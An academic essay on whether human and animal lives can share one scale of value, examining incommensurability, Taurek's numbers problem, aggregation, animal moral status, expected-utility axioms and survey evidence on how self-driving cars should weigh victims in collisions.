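A legislator can rank human life above animals without deciding whether people and animals have values on one scale. Many people would deny that they do, and some would say the same of any two people. If they are right, a value-of-life model is mistaken in principle, however well it predicts what drivers do. But the denial can mean several things:

- Lives have no common measure. There is no unit in which one life counts so many times as much as another.
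- We cannot rank lives. Neither of two lives is better to save, and they are not equally good to save either.
- We may not trade lives. It is wrong to give up one life for another, or for anything else, whatever their values are.

These claims are easy to confuse because philosophers use the word "incommensurable" for what Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) calls "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the same definition. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection uses the word only for things without a common unit, and calls things incomparable when we can say only how they do not relate.

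Chang's usage is clearer, because things can be ranked without a unit to measure them. She writes that one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Nearly everyone would save a person before a dog, but few could say how much more the person counts. The ban on trading lives is a separate matter, because someone may believe that five deaths are exactly five times as bad as one and still think that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give his organs to five others.

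Chang also points out that every comparison needs a respect in which one thing is better than another. The calculation that made a pig worth more than five hundred dogs was wrong because it mixed two respects. For a car's decisions, the relevant respect is presumably how morally important it is to spare each victim.

### The small-improvement test

Raz tests whether two options are equally good by improving one of them slightly. In his example, someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary would make that career the better one, but it doesn't seem to.

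The same test applies to driving. Suppose a driver must hit either a dog or a parked vintage car that would cost $30,000 to repair, and she can't decide which is worse.

1. Hitting the parked car is neither better nor worse than hitting the dog.
2. A repair bill of $29,990 is better than one of $30,000.
3. Even with the lower bill, hitting the parked car is not better than hitting the dog.
4. So the two original options were not equally good, and since neither was better, she cannot rank them.

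One reply is that one option may be worse without the driver knowing it, in which case she has no right to assert the first step. Another is that "worse" is vague, as "bald" is, so it is neither true nor false that hitting the dog is worse. Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but argues that they may still be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". She notes that even two almost identical philosophers, one slightly clearer and the other slightly more technical, can pass the test, though it is hard to believe that we can't compare them.

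Chang has another argument for comparability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with artists. A road version starts with a scratched hubcap, which is clearly less bad than a dead dog, and raises the damage ten dollars at a time to $30,000. If adding ten dollars of damage can never make comparable harms incomparable, the dog's death is comparable with all these losses. Critics object that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The objection is fair, since many small steps could lead gradually from clear comparisons to unclear ones.

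The test gives no reason to doubt that a person ranks above one dog, but it matters more when there are many dogs. If someone can't decide between one person and 10,000 dogs, and still can't when another thousand dogs are added, then her values contain at best a range of exchange rates rather than an exact one.

### Dignity and price

Immanuel Kant distinguished dignity from price in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Something has a price if we can replace it with an equivalent, and a dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. This suggests an argument against putting people on any scale:

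1. Persons have dignity and not a price, so nothing can compensate for the loss of one.
2. If two things are on a common scale, enough of one can compensate for the loss of the other.
3. So persons are on no common scale with anything.

The second premise is false as it stands. Strict priority ranks people and dogs in a single order, even though no number of dogs outweighs one person. The philosopher James Griffin calls this relation "trumping", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trumping is compatible with exact measurement.

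Even a scale with a single number can treat a person's death as worse than the deaths of any number of dogs. Suppose the first dog's death counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/4 and so on, so the total always stays below 2. If a person's death counts as 1,050, saving any number of dogs can't make up for it or justify more than a 0.19% risk of killing someone. But the tenth dog's death then counts for only about 0.002, although that dog has as much to lose as the first.

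The premise is true of the expected-harm formula, where every dog adds the same amount. The argument therefore applies to that formula, if one accepts that nothing can compensate for a person. It also raises a difficulty about weighing people against each other, because a being with dignity in Kant's sense has no equivalent, not even another person, whereas two people outweigh one on both of the scales just described.

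Being above all price is itself a rank, so dignity does not support the claim that we cannot rank people and things. Chang makes a similar point about friendship and money in reply to Raz, who holds that a true friend judges the two incomparable. Chang argues that someone who refuses to consider selling a friend for a dollar does rank them, because that person thinks the friendship is worth far more.

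### Saving one or saving five

If no person is an equivalent for another, it is unclear why a car should hit one pedestrian instead of five. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argues that numbers alone give us no reason to do so. He imagines having a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. If Taurek had no special tie to any of them, he would flip a coin to give each person an equal chance. He would do the same if he had to choose between saving fifty people and saving one.

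If the choice were between saving one object from a fire and saving five equally valuable ones, Taurek would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But a person's death matters to him mainly because of what that person loses. David would lose as much by dying as any of the other five people would, and nobody would lose five times as much. When someone says that five deaths are worse than one, Taurek asks for whom they are worse. He adds that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine.

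He also argues that if David owned the drug, David could keep it without wronging anyone, and that a third party may therefore give it to David.

Parfit (1978) answers in *Innumerate Ethics* that David's permission is a permission to favour himself. People may often save their own arm instead of a stranger's life, but it doesn't follow that a bystander may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepts that a bystander may do this, which makes his principle hard to believe. Parfit also replies that fifty headaches in one person's life can together be as bad as a migraine, though none of them is a migraine. He sees no reason why "the sum of suffering" should lose its meaning when fifty different people have the headaches.

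Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, also rejects Taurek's view that only what each person loses matters, and argues that numbers are always relevant. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that the fairness of a coin toss could still matter more than one extra life when there are 1,000,000 people on one side and 1,000,001 on the other.

Taurek's view has a further problem, which he mentions in a footnote and leaves aside. Suppose we can save Ann alone, Ann and Bob, or Carl. Saving Ann and Bob is surely better than saving Ann alone. But Taurek would toss a coin between Carl and Ann, and between Carl and the pair. If a toss meant the options were equally good, saving Ann alone would be as good as saving Ann and Bob. Taurek must therefore say that he can't rank Carl against either, as in the small-improvement test. Someone willing to switch to any option that isn't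 worse could then go from saving the pair to saving Carl, and from saving Carl to saving only Ann. In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen (2014) argues that the view does lead to inconsistent choices.

Counting people also doesn't require adding up the value of their lives. Philosophers often explain why numbers matter by adding up value (Henning 2023), but Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have proposed balancing people one against one. David's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and the other four break the tie. This gives a reason to save the five without measuring how much any life is worth. But the method only works between equals, so it can't be used to work out how many dogs would balance a person.

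Taurek's own concern for people's chances can favour saving the larger group when a car's designers set the rule in advance. As in the German Ethics Commission's argument, this rule may give most people a better chance of survival than a coin toss would, though not those who usually travel alone.

Taurek doesn't discuss dogs in these cases, but his method is easy to extend to them. If a dog loses less by dying than a person does, then no dog in a group loses as much as the person, however large the group is. A fence loses nothing when a car hits it, so in a choice between a dog and a fence we would compare the dog's loss with the owner's. If ten neighbours owned the fence and would each pay $200, we would compare the dog's loss with $200, not $2,000.

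### Headaches, risks and deaths

Refusing to add small harms together also creates problems. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends the claim that some number of mild headaches is worse than one person's death. He addresses his argument to consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are. One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which are less bad than some larger number of lesser injuries, and so on, down to broken ankles, sprained ankles and finally mild headaches. If each step is right and "less bad than" is transitive, one death is less bad than enough mild headaches.

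One could avoid the conclusion by denying a step in the argument, but then some injury must be worse than any number of slightly milder ones. If that injury is death, a single death is worse than the mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds incredible. One could instead give up transitivity, but then a driver might have to choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches, with each option better than one of the others and worse than the remaining one. One could also call deaths and headaches incomparable, but that would not explain why causing the death is wrong and allowing the headaches is right.

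Norcross also argues that we already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, yet most people don't think it wrong to allow higher speeds for convenience. He answers the objection that drivers consent to the risk and benefit from taking it by pointing out that the victims include children, pedestrians and people who die from exhaust fumes. This is a good answer for those victims, but most road users gain time in return for a small risk to themselves, whereas someone who must die to cure other people's headaches gains little or nothing.

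Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing risks. One death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, because those risks would kill five people on average. But it is better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day. At the US Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $14.20, and many people would pay more than that to avoid the headache. So one death is better than five million headaches. Someone who thinks like Taurek will reject the first comparison, since none of the five million has nearly as much at stake as the one person who would die.

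A similar chain threatens strict priority for people over dogs. Most people would presumably accept a bruise to a stranger if it saved a thousand dogs. If enough bruises are worse than a broken ankle, and so on up to a death, then enough dead dogs are worse than a dead person. The chain extends to property if losing a family's uninsured house is worse than a dog's death, because enough lost houses would then be worse than a person's death.

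### Counting only serious claims

Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to reconcile these judgements with a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. Each person has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they stand to lose. Under this principle, we add up only the claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and satisfy the claims with the larger total.

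Suppose that a person's claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, from being bedridden 50, and from a broken leg 6, and that a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Three people who would be bedridden then outweigh one who would die, by 150 to 100. No number of people with broken legs can outweigh the one who would die, because 6 is less than a tenth of 100 and so their claims don't count.

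These numbers also produce a cycle. Broken legs do count against the claims of the three people who would be bedridden, and fifty broken legs outweigh those claims by 300 to 150. So the fifty outweigh the three, the three outweigh the one, and the one outweighs the fifty. Mann defends this kind of view in *The relevance view*, but reports that Patrick Tomlin has criticized it for violating plausible requirements of consistency. We could instead compare every claim with the strongest one in the whole situation, which would exclude the broken legs and save the three. But if it then became impossible to save the one, we would have to switch from the three to the fifty, as happened with the threshold for negligible risks.

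Limited aggregation can give appealing answers about people and dogs. If a dog's claim to its life is 1/1,050 as strong as a person's, it is too weak to count against the person's, so a car should never kill a person to save any number of dogs. But a dog's life could outweigh a person's bruise, which strict priority doesn't allow. In a choice between a dog and a fence, the fence owner's claim to avoid a small repair bill may be too weak to count, even if many owners have such claims. The claim of someone about to lose an uninsured house would count, and might be stronger than the dog's.

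These answers assume that what matters is the relative strength of the claims. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, bases the view on sympathy instead. We could sympathize with someone who kept the use of her legs instead of saving a stranger's life, but not with someone who let the stranger die to avoid a headache. It is not obvious how this applies to dogs. If we could also sympathize with a dog that bit a stranger to death to save its own life, dogs' lives might count against people's, and enough dogs would then outweigh a person.

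Risk is another problem. If a one-in-a-million risk of death gives a person only a millionth of a full claim, a car may ignore that risk to save a dog, but across a fleet such risks add up to deaths. If the risk gives a full claim, the car must never put a person at any risk to save a dog, which amounts to strict priority for people.

### What a dog can claim

Peter Singer argues in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that we should give equal consideration to equal interests, so the same amount of pain matters as much in a dog as in a person. He does not conclude that their lives are equally valuable, because a being that is aware of itself and plans for the future generally loses more by dying. Utilitarians such as Singer add up losses, so if a person loses ten times as much as a dog by dying, the deaths of eleven dogs are a greater loss than the death of one person.

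In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan thinks that this leaves out moral status. On his view, beings with more developed mental capacities have a higher status, and the same loss counts for more when it happens to them. If a dog's status were a tenth of a person's, it would take over a hundred dogs to outweigh the person in the example. Kagan's view fits a value-of-life model well, though someone would have to set each species' status. He suggests that in practice we might use only a few levels.

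Tom Regan gives dogs a higher standing than Kagan does, but favors them over people less often. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he describes a lifeboat that has room for four but holds four people and a dog. Regan believes the dog has the same inherent value as each person, but he would throw the dog overboard because death would harm any of the people more. He would do the same with a million dogs, since no single dog would lose as much as a person would.

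Regan compares individuals here, as Taurek does, but unlike Taurek he would save the larger number when the harms are about equal. His principle would also favour saving a dog's life over sparing a person a bruise. Someone with only a few days to live might lose less by dying than a healthy young dog, and the principle would then seem to favour the dog, which is awkward for people who want humans to come first simply because they are human.

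In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers the formula "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under this formula, we may sacrifice an animal when others gain more than it loses, but we may not sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. Nozick doubts that utilitarianism alone is enough even for animals.

Nozick's formula is mainly about what we may do, so it could be correct even if people and dogs had values on one scale. It forbids a car from swerving into a pedestrian to save a thousand dogs. The formula is less clear about what the car should do if the pedestrian is in its lane and the dogs are in the next. Hitting the pedestrian might count as sacrificing her, or only as failing to save her. In the second case, we would have to add up the benefits to everyone, and the total might favor saving the dogs.

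### The argument from consistent choice

One can argue for a single scale without any theory of what people or dogs are worth. A car can't refuse to choose, and its designers would presumably want its choices to be consistent. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that consistent choices under risk imply a scale, given these conditions:

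- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, replacing B with A in a gamble makes the gamble better.

Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they gave every outcome a number and took the option with the best expected number. We can find the numbers by asking about risks. If a 1 in 1,050 chance that a person dies, with nobody hurt otherwise, is exactly as bad as the certain death of a dog, then the dog's death is 1/1,050 as bad as the person's. This is the exchange rate that the expected-harm formula requires. Unlike the coefficients from the driving experiment, it does not depend on an arbitrary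 zero, because we measure both deaths against the outcome in which nobody is hurt.

The result gives a number to each outcome, not to each victim, so two dead dogs need not be twice as bad as one. It is also compatible with caring about whether the car swerved. Giving each victim a value and adding those values up requires a separate argument.

Critics of completeness point to cases like the dog and the vintage car. Robert Aumann, who developed a version of the theory without this axiom in 1962, called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. The fact that the driver hits one of the two doesn't show that she ranked them, since she could have chosen at random. As Boot (2017) notes, Raz believes that incommensurability is common and does not prevent a justified choice. Chang disagrees, because she thinks a choice is justified only if some comparison supports it.

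Without completeness, a car could use a range of values and act on the comparisons that hold across the whole range. Suppose that its designers agree only that a person counts for between 500 and 50,000 dogs, and that the car can save a dog by taking a risk of killing a person:

| Risk of killing a person | Expected harm, in dogs' deaths | What the range implies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 to 2,500 | Hit the dog |
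| 0.1% | 0.5 to 50 | No answer |
| 0.001% | 0.005 to 0.5 | Take the risk |

The designers would still need a rule for the middle case, and a careless one could lead the car to a plan worse than its first. Chang imagines someone who can't rank tea against coffee and so trades hot tea for coffee, then the coffee for lukewarm tea. Similarly, a car that replans several times a second might switch from hitting a dog to hitting the vintage car, and then to hitting the dog and scraping a wall. It can avoid this by keeping its current plan unless a new one is better. Incomplete values are therefore workable, although the plan the car happens to start with will sometimes determine what it hits.

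Critics of continuity hold that any risk to a person, however small, is worse than the certain death of a dog and not worth taking to save money. But people drive to the shop to save a few dollars, which slightly raises the chance that someone dies. Giving up continuity also doesn't get rid of numbers, since Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that the other axioms lead to a list of numbers compared in order, which is strict priority. The numbers lower on the list would then almost never affect a car's choice, so completeness seems the better axiom to give up.

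Taurek's coin toss conflicts with independence. He thinks tossing a coin between two strangers is better than simply picking one, even if it doesn't matter which of them lives. Independence implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is no better than either. The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967. Counting the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome can answer the objection, but then the numbers measure more than the value of the victims.

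### Why people dislike weighing lives

Many people feel that it is wrong even to consider such trades. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested this reaction in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* with a story about a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a boy called Johnny, or on the hospital's other needs. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against money. In another version, which they call a tragic trade-off, he had to choose between saving Johnny and saving a second boy who needed a transplant.

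Participants judged the administrator harshly if he chose the money. Even when he saved Johnny, they thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time than if he decided at once. In the tragic version, they thought more of him if he deliberated for a long time. Reading about the taboo trade-off also made people more willing to support an organ donation campaign, as if they wanted to distance themselves from the trade-off.

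Participants in the experiment thought the right answer was obvious, so they evidently ranked a boy's life against a million dollars. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the two are incomparable. The participants' reaction better fits Raz's remark that seriously considering an offer of money for a friend already suggests that one is a poor friend. It is evidence about what people think of someone who weighs a life against money, and perhaps about which trades they believe are forbidden.

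The reaction may also depend on what the money would buy. A million dollars for better equipment could save other children, and an administrator who compared Johnny with those children would face something closer to a tragic trade-off. Reactions to a car that passes a cyclist closely to save its passengers time may likewise depend on how its makers describe the choice, even though the risk to the cyclist is the same. Most people will probably find the choice repugnant if the makers describe it as minutes against a cyclist's life, but few will notice that a life is at stake if they describe it as how much room to leave when overtaking.

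## Whether people's choices can justify a machine's values

People's unease about weighing lives and their choices in driving experiments are both facts about people, and either could be mistaken. An engineer who gives a car the values that best fit those choices therefore needs a reason to think the car should act on those values.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling pressed this point against the 2017 driving experiment in a *Commentary* (2017). One of his objections concerns a step from psychology to ethics:

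1. People's intuitions about when it is permissible to cause harm vary with the context.
2. So "There is no ground truth in our ethical intuitions which holds irrespective of context."

Keeling takes the quoted sentence to express particularism, the view that no set of general principles settles what is right in every situation. He argues that moving from people's choices to this view needs a defence, which Sütfeld and colleagues do not give. People's estimates of a line's length vary with the arrows drawn at its ends, but the length stays the same. A general principle can also require different actions in different contexts, as when minimizing harm means swerving in one street and braking in another.

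In their 2018 reply, Sütfeld and colleagues say that they were writing about behaviour and intuitions, not moral truth. Because choices depend on context, researchers who want to know how people choose on the road should test them in a setting that resembles a road. This argument holds whether or not particularism is true, so it answers the objection. But it only justifies how they measured people's choices, and gives no reason for machines to copy those choices.

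Keeling's other objection is about copying:

1. In simulated collisions, people tend to spare one kind of victim rather than another.
2. So cars in similar collisions ought to do the same.

Keeling sees no reason to believe that the right act in a collision is whatever people's snap judgements favour, though the conclusion would follow if it were. The people who write a car's software have time to think, unlike drivers in a collision. He would start from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, which looks for principles that people could justify to one another. He thinks a theory is still the better starting point even if cars later learn to make better moral decisions. For decisions that don't involve morality, he notes, we would start from expected utility theory rather than the habits of ordinary drivers.

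### What the reply concedes

Sütfeld and colleagues answer that drivers who had four seconds to decide chose very consistently, which hardly suggests that their thinking had broken down. Consistency shows that the choices were not random, but people can agree on a mistake, and four seconds leaves little time for reflection. With even less time, choices may not express values at all. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a small driving study in which participants had two seconds to react. Only 62.5% avoided five pedestrians in one lane when the other lane was empty.

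The authors' criticism of the alternative is stronger. Philosophers do not agree on a best moral theory, and utilitarianism requires minimizing harm without specifying how to measure it. Keeling's analogy has the same gap, because expected utility theory provides a way to combine values with probabilities but not a way to determine what a dog is worth. The authors hope that experiments can supply such numbers, help to decide where theories conflict, and draw attention to things that theories neglect, such as animals, but the 2017 choices don't supply an exchange rate either.

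Sütfeld and colleagues also deny that they want cars to copy people unreflectively. They would use the fitted values only as a starting point, which engineers could correct with higher-level rules from the law or a moral theory. They thereby concede Keeling's main point, because if a rule can show that a fitted value is wrong, then people's choices are not what makes a value right. In 2017 they had held that a car's ethical decisions should follow the decisions people make in the same context, but in their reply they treat this only as a default.

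Defaults can still matter a lot. German law would rule out valuing the boy and the man differently, but it gives little guidance on how large a repair bill justifies hitting a dog. The fitted values would therefore have the most influence where law and moral theory do little to check them.

One reason to trust such a default is that widely shared moral judgements may be evidence of what is right, though they are weaker evidence if they change with the wording of the question. Another reason is that people who share the road with these cars deserve a say in how the cars behave, even if the majority is sometimes wrong. This second reason supports the default only if the choices express what people want from cars and everyone's choices count.

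### The same choice in text and in a headset

In 2019, Sütfeld and colleagues tested whether the method of asking changes the answers. In the first study, 85 people chose between obstacles 20 times in a realistic street scene and 20 times in plain text. Half wore a headset and had about four seconds to choose, while the others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In the second study, 93 people wore headsets and had either about four seconds or less than two.

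Participants nearly always saved children and seldom saved elderly people, whatever the method. The effects of age were weaker when participants had less than two seconds to decide, but the researchers found no such change between four seconds and unlimited time. They conclude that the methods measure very similar things.

This only partly answers Keeling's worry about time pressure, because participants without a time limit still gave 72% of their answers to the text version, and 82% of their answers to the street scene, within the headset users' time limits. The study therefore mostly compared quick answers with quick answers. Some of its null results are also uncertain. For example, using a headset raised the estimated value of elderly people by 2.0 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 5.0, so a large effect cannot be ruled out.

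The value of elderly people did change in the second study. It was 4.6 higher in the street scene than in the text, a large shift given the model's overall penalty of 6.9 for being elderly. The word "elderly" may make people think only of age. The virtual figures may also have looked too young, since some participants said they needed longer to tell them from other adults. The value of children did not fall in the street scene, so realism did not simply make age matter less. An engineer looking for the value of an old pedestrian would get quite different numbers from the text and the street scene.

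Pucci and Gagliardi report that the study method affects choices much more outside traffic. In a later footbridge study, as in the experiment by Francis and colleagues, participants were more willing to push someone in virtual reality (53%) than in a survey (18%). Traffic choices may be more stable because people mainly have to compare victims, while in the footbridge case they have to decide whether they may use someone's body to stop a trolley. Even in traffic, participants in another experiment in the review were more willing to have their car protect five pedestrians at their own risk if they believed that other drivers had chosen this. Car designers who publish what most people choose may therefore change the choices they are trying to measure.

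The newest evidence shows that the method can even reverse a judgement. In September 2026, Cecchini and colleagues reported how 457 professional ethicists judged drivers in ordinary traffic. Some read about a driver and others watched the same story as a video, then rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was from 1 to 10:

| What the driver did | Rating after reading | Rating after watching |
|---|---|---|
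| Obeyed the traffic rule | 3.79 | 4.94 |
| Broke the traffic rule | 5.17 | 3.28 |
| Avoided a collision | 5.47 | 4.18 |
| Had a collision | 3.50 | 4.05 |

Readers preferred drivers who broke the rule, while viewers preferred drivers who obeyed it, so the rule appeared to make almost no difference when the two groups were averaged. A collision mattered a great deal to readers but hardly at all to viewers. The researchers say they have no compelling explanation for the readers' preference, though some readers may have seen the violations as minor.

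The scenes were not life-threatening and the drivers were human, so the reversal does not apply directly to the question of whom a self-driving car should hit. It is still a problem for anyone who hopes to replace drivers' snap judgements with expert opinion. The ethicists worked in moral philosophy or a related field and had no collision to react to, yet their judgements depended on whether they read or watched the story. Whether they favoured consequences, duties or character had no measurable effect.

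### What drivers do and what people want from cars

Even stable driving choices might be the wrong evidence, because people may want a car to behave differently from a driver. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) had participants watch dilemmas as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer and judge which of two actions was more acceptable. Participants judged cars and human drivers largely alike, but more often wanted the car to minimize harm. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* notes that several studies suggest people want self-driving cars and human drivers to make similar choices.

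People's choices differ more between driving a car and deciding how it should drive. Kallioinen and colleagues cite an experiment by Luzuriaga and colleagues in which people programming a car were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians than people driving in a simulator were. People's answers can also change when they are buying a car. Kallioinen and colleagues cite research by Bonnefon and colleagues, whose participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more lives but preferred to buy cars that protected occupants.

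People's answers also depend on whose place they imagine themselves in. When Kallioinen and colleagues' participants saw the scene as pedestrians, they preferred actions that endangered the car's occupants instead of themselves, but they did not favour themselves over other pedestrians in the same way. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which draws on more than ten thousand decisions in seven studies, found a similar bias towards whichever side people had in mind. Asking people to think as observers did not necessarily remove the bias.

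The programmer's answer seems the most relevant to setting a car's values, since it concerns a rule for many future cases rather than one driver's reaction. If so, an engineer who wants people's opinions should ask them about rules directly, which the 2017 experiment did not do.

### When people may choose equality

Bigman and Gray asked Americans and Britons what rules self-driving cars should follow. In their main study, 1,129 people had to say whether the cars should, for example, kill men to save women or kill women to save men. Another 1,223 people could also choose to treat men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

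A logistic model fitted to the forced answers would give women a value ln(0.877/0.123) = 1.96 higher than men. That is three times the gap between the boy and the man in the driving experiment, yet almost nobody wanted cars to act on this preference. Most people seem to have used sex only to break a tie, and forcing them to choose turned this into a large difference in value. Bigman and Gray add that a forced choice between black and white people might reveal a racial bias, but that this would not mean people want racist cars on the road.

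In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions. The options that favoured one group mentioned killing, while the equal option did not. One could also describe equal treatment as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people, which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had tried to meet this concern in a second study, where the equal option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), although 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

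They also report unpublished data from the Moral Machine website. After their thirteen dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. Among 585,531 visitors, the most common position was the midpoint for sex, fitness and status, but not for age, where visitors leaned clearly towards saving the young. They also leaned strongly towards saving humans over pets, a question that Bigman and Gray had left out.

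The sliders avoid the loaded wording, but each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's previous choices, which may have influenced where the visitor left it. More than 99% of visitors moved at least one slider, but many didn't move all of them. The researchers therefore also analyzed the moved sliders separately and found a similar pattern.

The two teams agree more than their exchange suggests. Both found that most people choose equal treatment for sex, fitness and status when they can, so a car should not weigh these features using values taken from forced choices. The evidence on age is less clear, because about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equality while people using the sliders favoured the young.

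Part of the disagreement about age may come from two meanings of equality. Bergmann and colleagues distinguish equal treatment, which ignores age, from equal consideration, which can take into account that a child has more years left to enjoy. In their driving experiment, 72% of participants saved an adult rather than an elderly person. Someone could give a child and an older person equal consideration and still save the child, so a survey option to "treat the lives equally" does not distinguish between the two meanings.

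### Real mice and repeated questions

None of these participants believed that anyone would be hurt. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested whether this matters. They told participants that a machine was about to give five mice a painful but harmless shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse in another cage instead. The cages held live mice, but none received a shock. Other participants only read about the situation. Of those facing the mice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of the readers said they would.

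In log-odds, the real situation raised the willingness to press the button by ln(0.84/0.16) − ln(0.66/0.34) = 1.0. This suggests that hypothetical questions exaggerate people's reluctance to act, and therefore the omission bias. The experiment did not measure how people value different species, because all the victims were mice. Participants' answers to other trolley-style dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button. This is less surprising, because being willing to kill a person to save several others is quite different from being willing to shock a mouse.

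Researchers can't run the same test with people in front of a car. Pucci and Gagliardi discuss a principle that also limits how convincing a simulation can be: if it would be wrong to put participants through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to do so in a virtual setting that they experience as real. Under this principle, a driving experiment becomes harder to justify as it gets closer to the situation it is meant to represent.

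Repeating a question is easier, but few researchers do it. For *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked the same people, in ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should receive a kidney. On average, participants changed their answers to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time. They did so more often when they found a case difficult or took longer to answer.

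These changes would partly cancel out in an average over many people, but they are more serious for a model of one person's values. If someone answers fourteen controversial questions once, between one and three answers might well be different on another day, and the model would still record those answers as the person's values.

People also choose for reasons other than the worth of the victims. *All things equal*, an interview study with experts on self-driving vehicles, found that some experts preferred hitting one person to hitting a group, partly because a group's movements are harder to predict. A model fitted to their answers would count that reason as extra value for the group.

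### Turning answers into votes

If people disagree and their answers vary, a car's designers could let them vote. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* considers converting the Moral Machine's aggregated answers into costs. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, instead build a model of every voter. Their system has four steps:

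1. Collect choices. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes, which the system describes by features such as the number of girls or dogs and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
2. Fit a model for each voter. A weight for every feature gives each outcome a score, and random noise around the scores accounts for inconsistent answers.
3. Average the voters' weights to obtain a single summary model.
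4. Decide. When a dilemma arises, use the summary model to infer how the voters would rank the available outcomes, then apply a voting rule.

With this kind of model, a wide class of voting rules provably selects the outcome with the highest average score. For the last step, the car therefore only has to add up the weights instead of holding an election. The result is in effect a value-of-life model with some extra terms, and the vote determines its values.

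The authors applied the system to about 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors as a proof of concept. These visitors had made about fourteen comparisons each, which is very little for estimating more than twenty weights per person. Averaging also differs from a majority vote, as an invented example with three voters shows:

| Voter | Value of the dog | Value of the parked car | Spares |
|---|---|---|---|
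| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | Dog |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.5 | Dog |
| Third | 0.2 | 2.6 | Parked car |
| Average | 0.7 | 1.23 | Parked car |

Two of the three voters would spare the dog, but averaging their weights favors sparing the parked car. This could be justified if the third voter's large weights show that they care more, but the model sets everyone's noise at the same level, so large weights can also mean that a voter answers very consistently. In that case, the system gives more influence to decisive people than to hesitant ones. Noothigattu and colleagues found that the summary model agreed with a vote among the individual models in about 98% of choices between two outcomes. The problem is therefore rare in their data, but we expect it in close cases, where a vote matters most.

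### Who wins, who votes and who can't

A vote can also be unfair to a minority. Suppose 60% of voters would rather endanger a car's occupants and 40% would rather endanger pedestrians, and all feel equally strongly. A car that follows the majority will endanger its occupants every time, not 60% of the time. In ordinary politics, a group that loses one vote may win the next, but here the same group loses in every accident of this type. A lottery weighted by votes would share the risk more evenly, though many people would find it strange for a car to draw lots. If the majority is prejudiced, the car will also act on that prejudice. Designers can remove a feature such as social status from the model, but they need a reason other than the vote to do so.

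The outcome also depends on who votes. The Moral Machine's visitors were mostly young, educated men, and the countries in its Southern group showed a much weaker preference for humans over pets. A dog's value might therefore depend on whether a city, a country or the whole world votes, and the system offers no way to choose between these electorates. Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers have to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them before aggregating them. These decisions are themselves ethical, and a vote can't settle them unless someone first decides who may vote.

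Animals have no vote, so their deaths count only as much as human voters care about them, just as the owners' survey valued a dog by what its owner would pay. If every voter gave stray dogs a value of zero, the procedure would still be fair to the voters, but a car using those values would run over strays to avoid a scratch.

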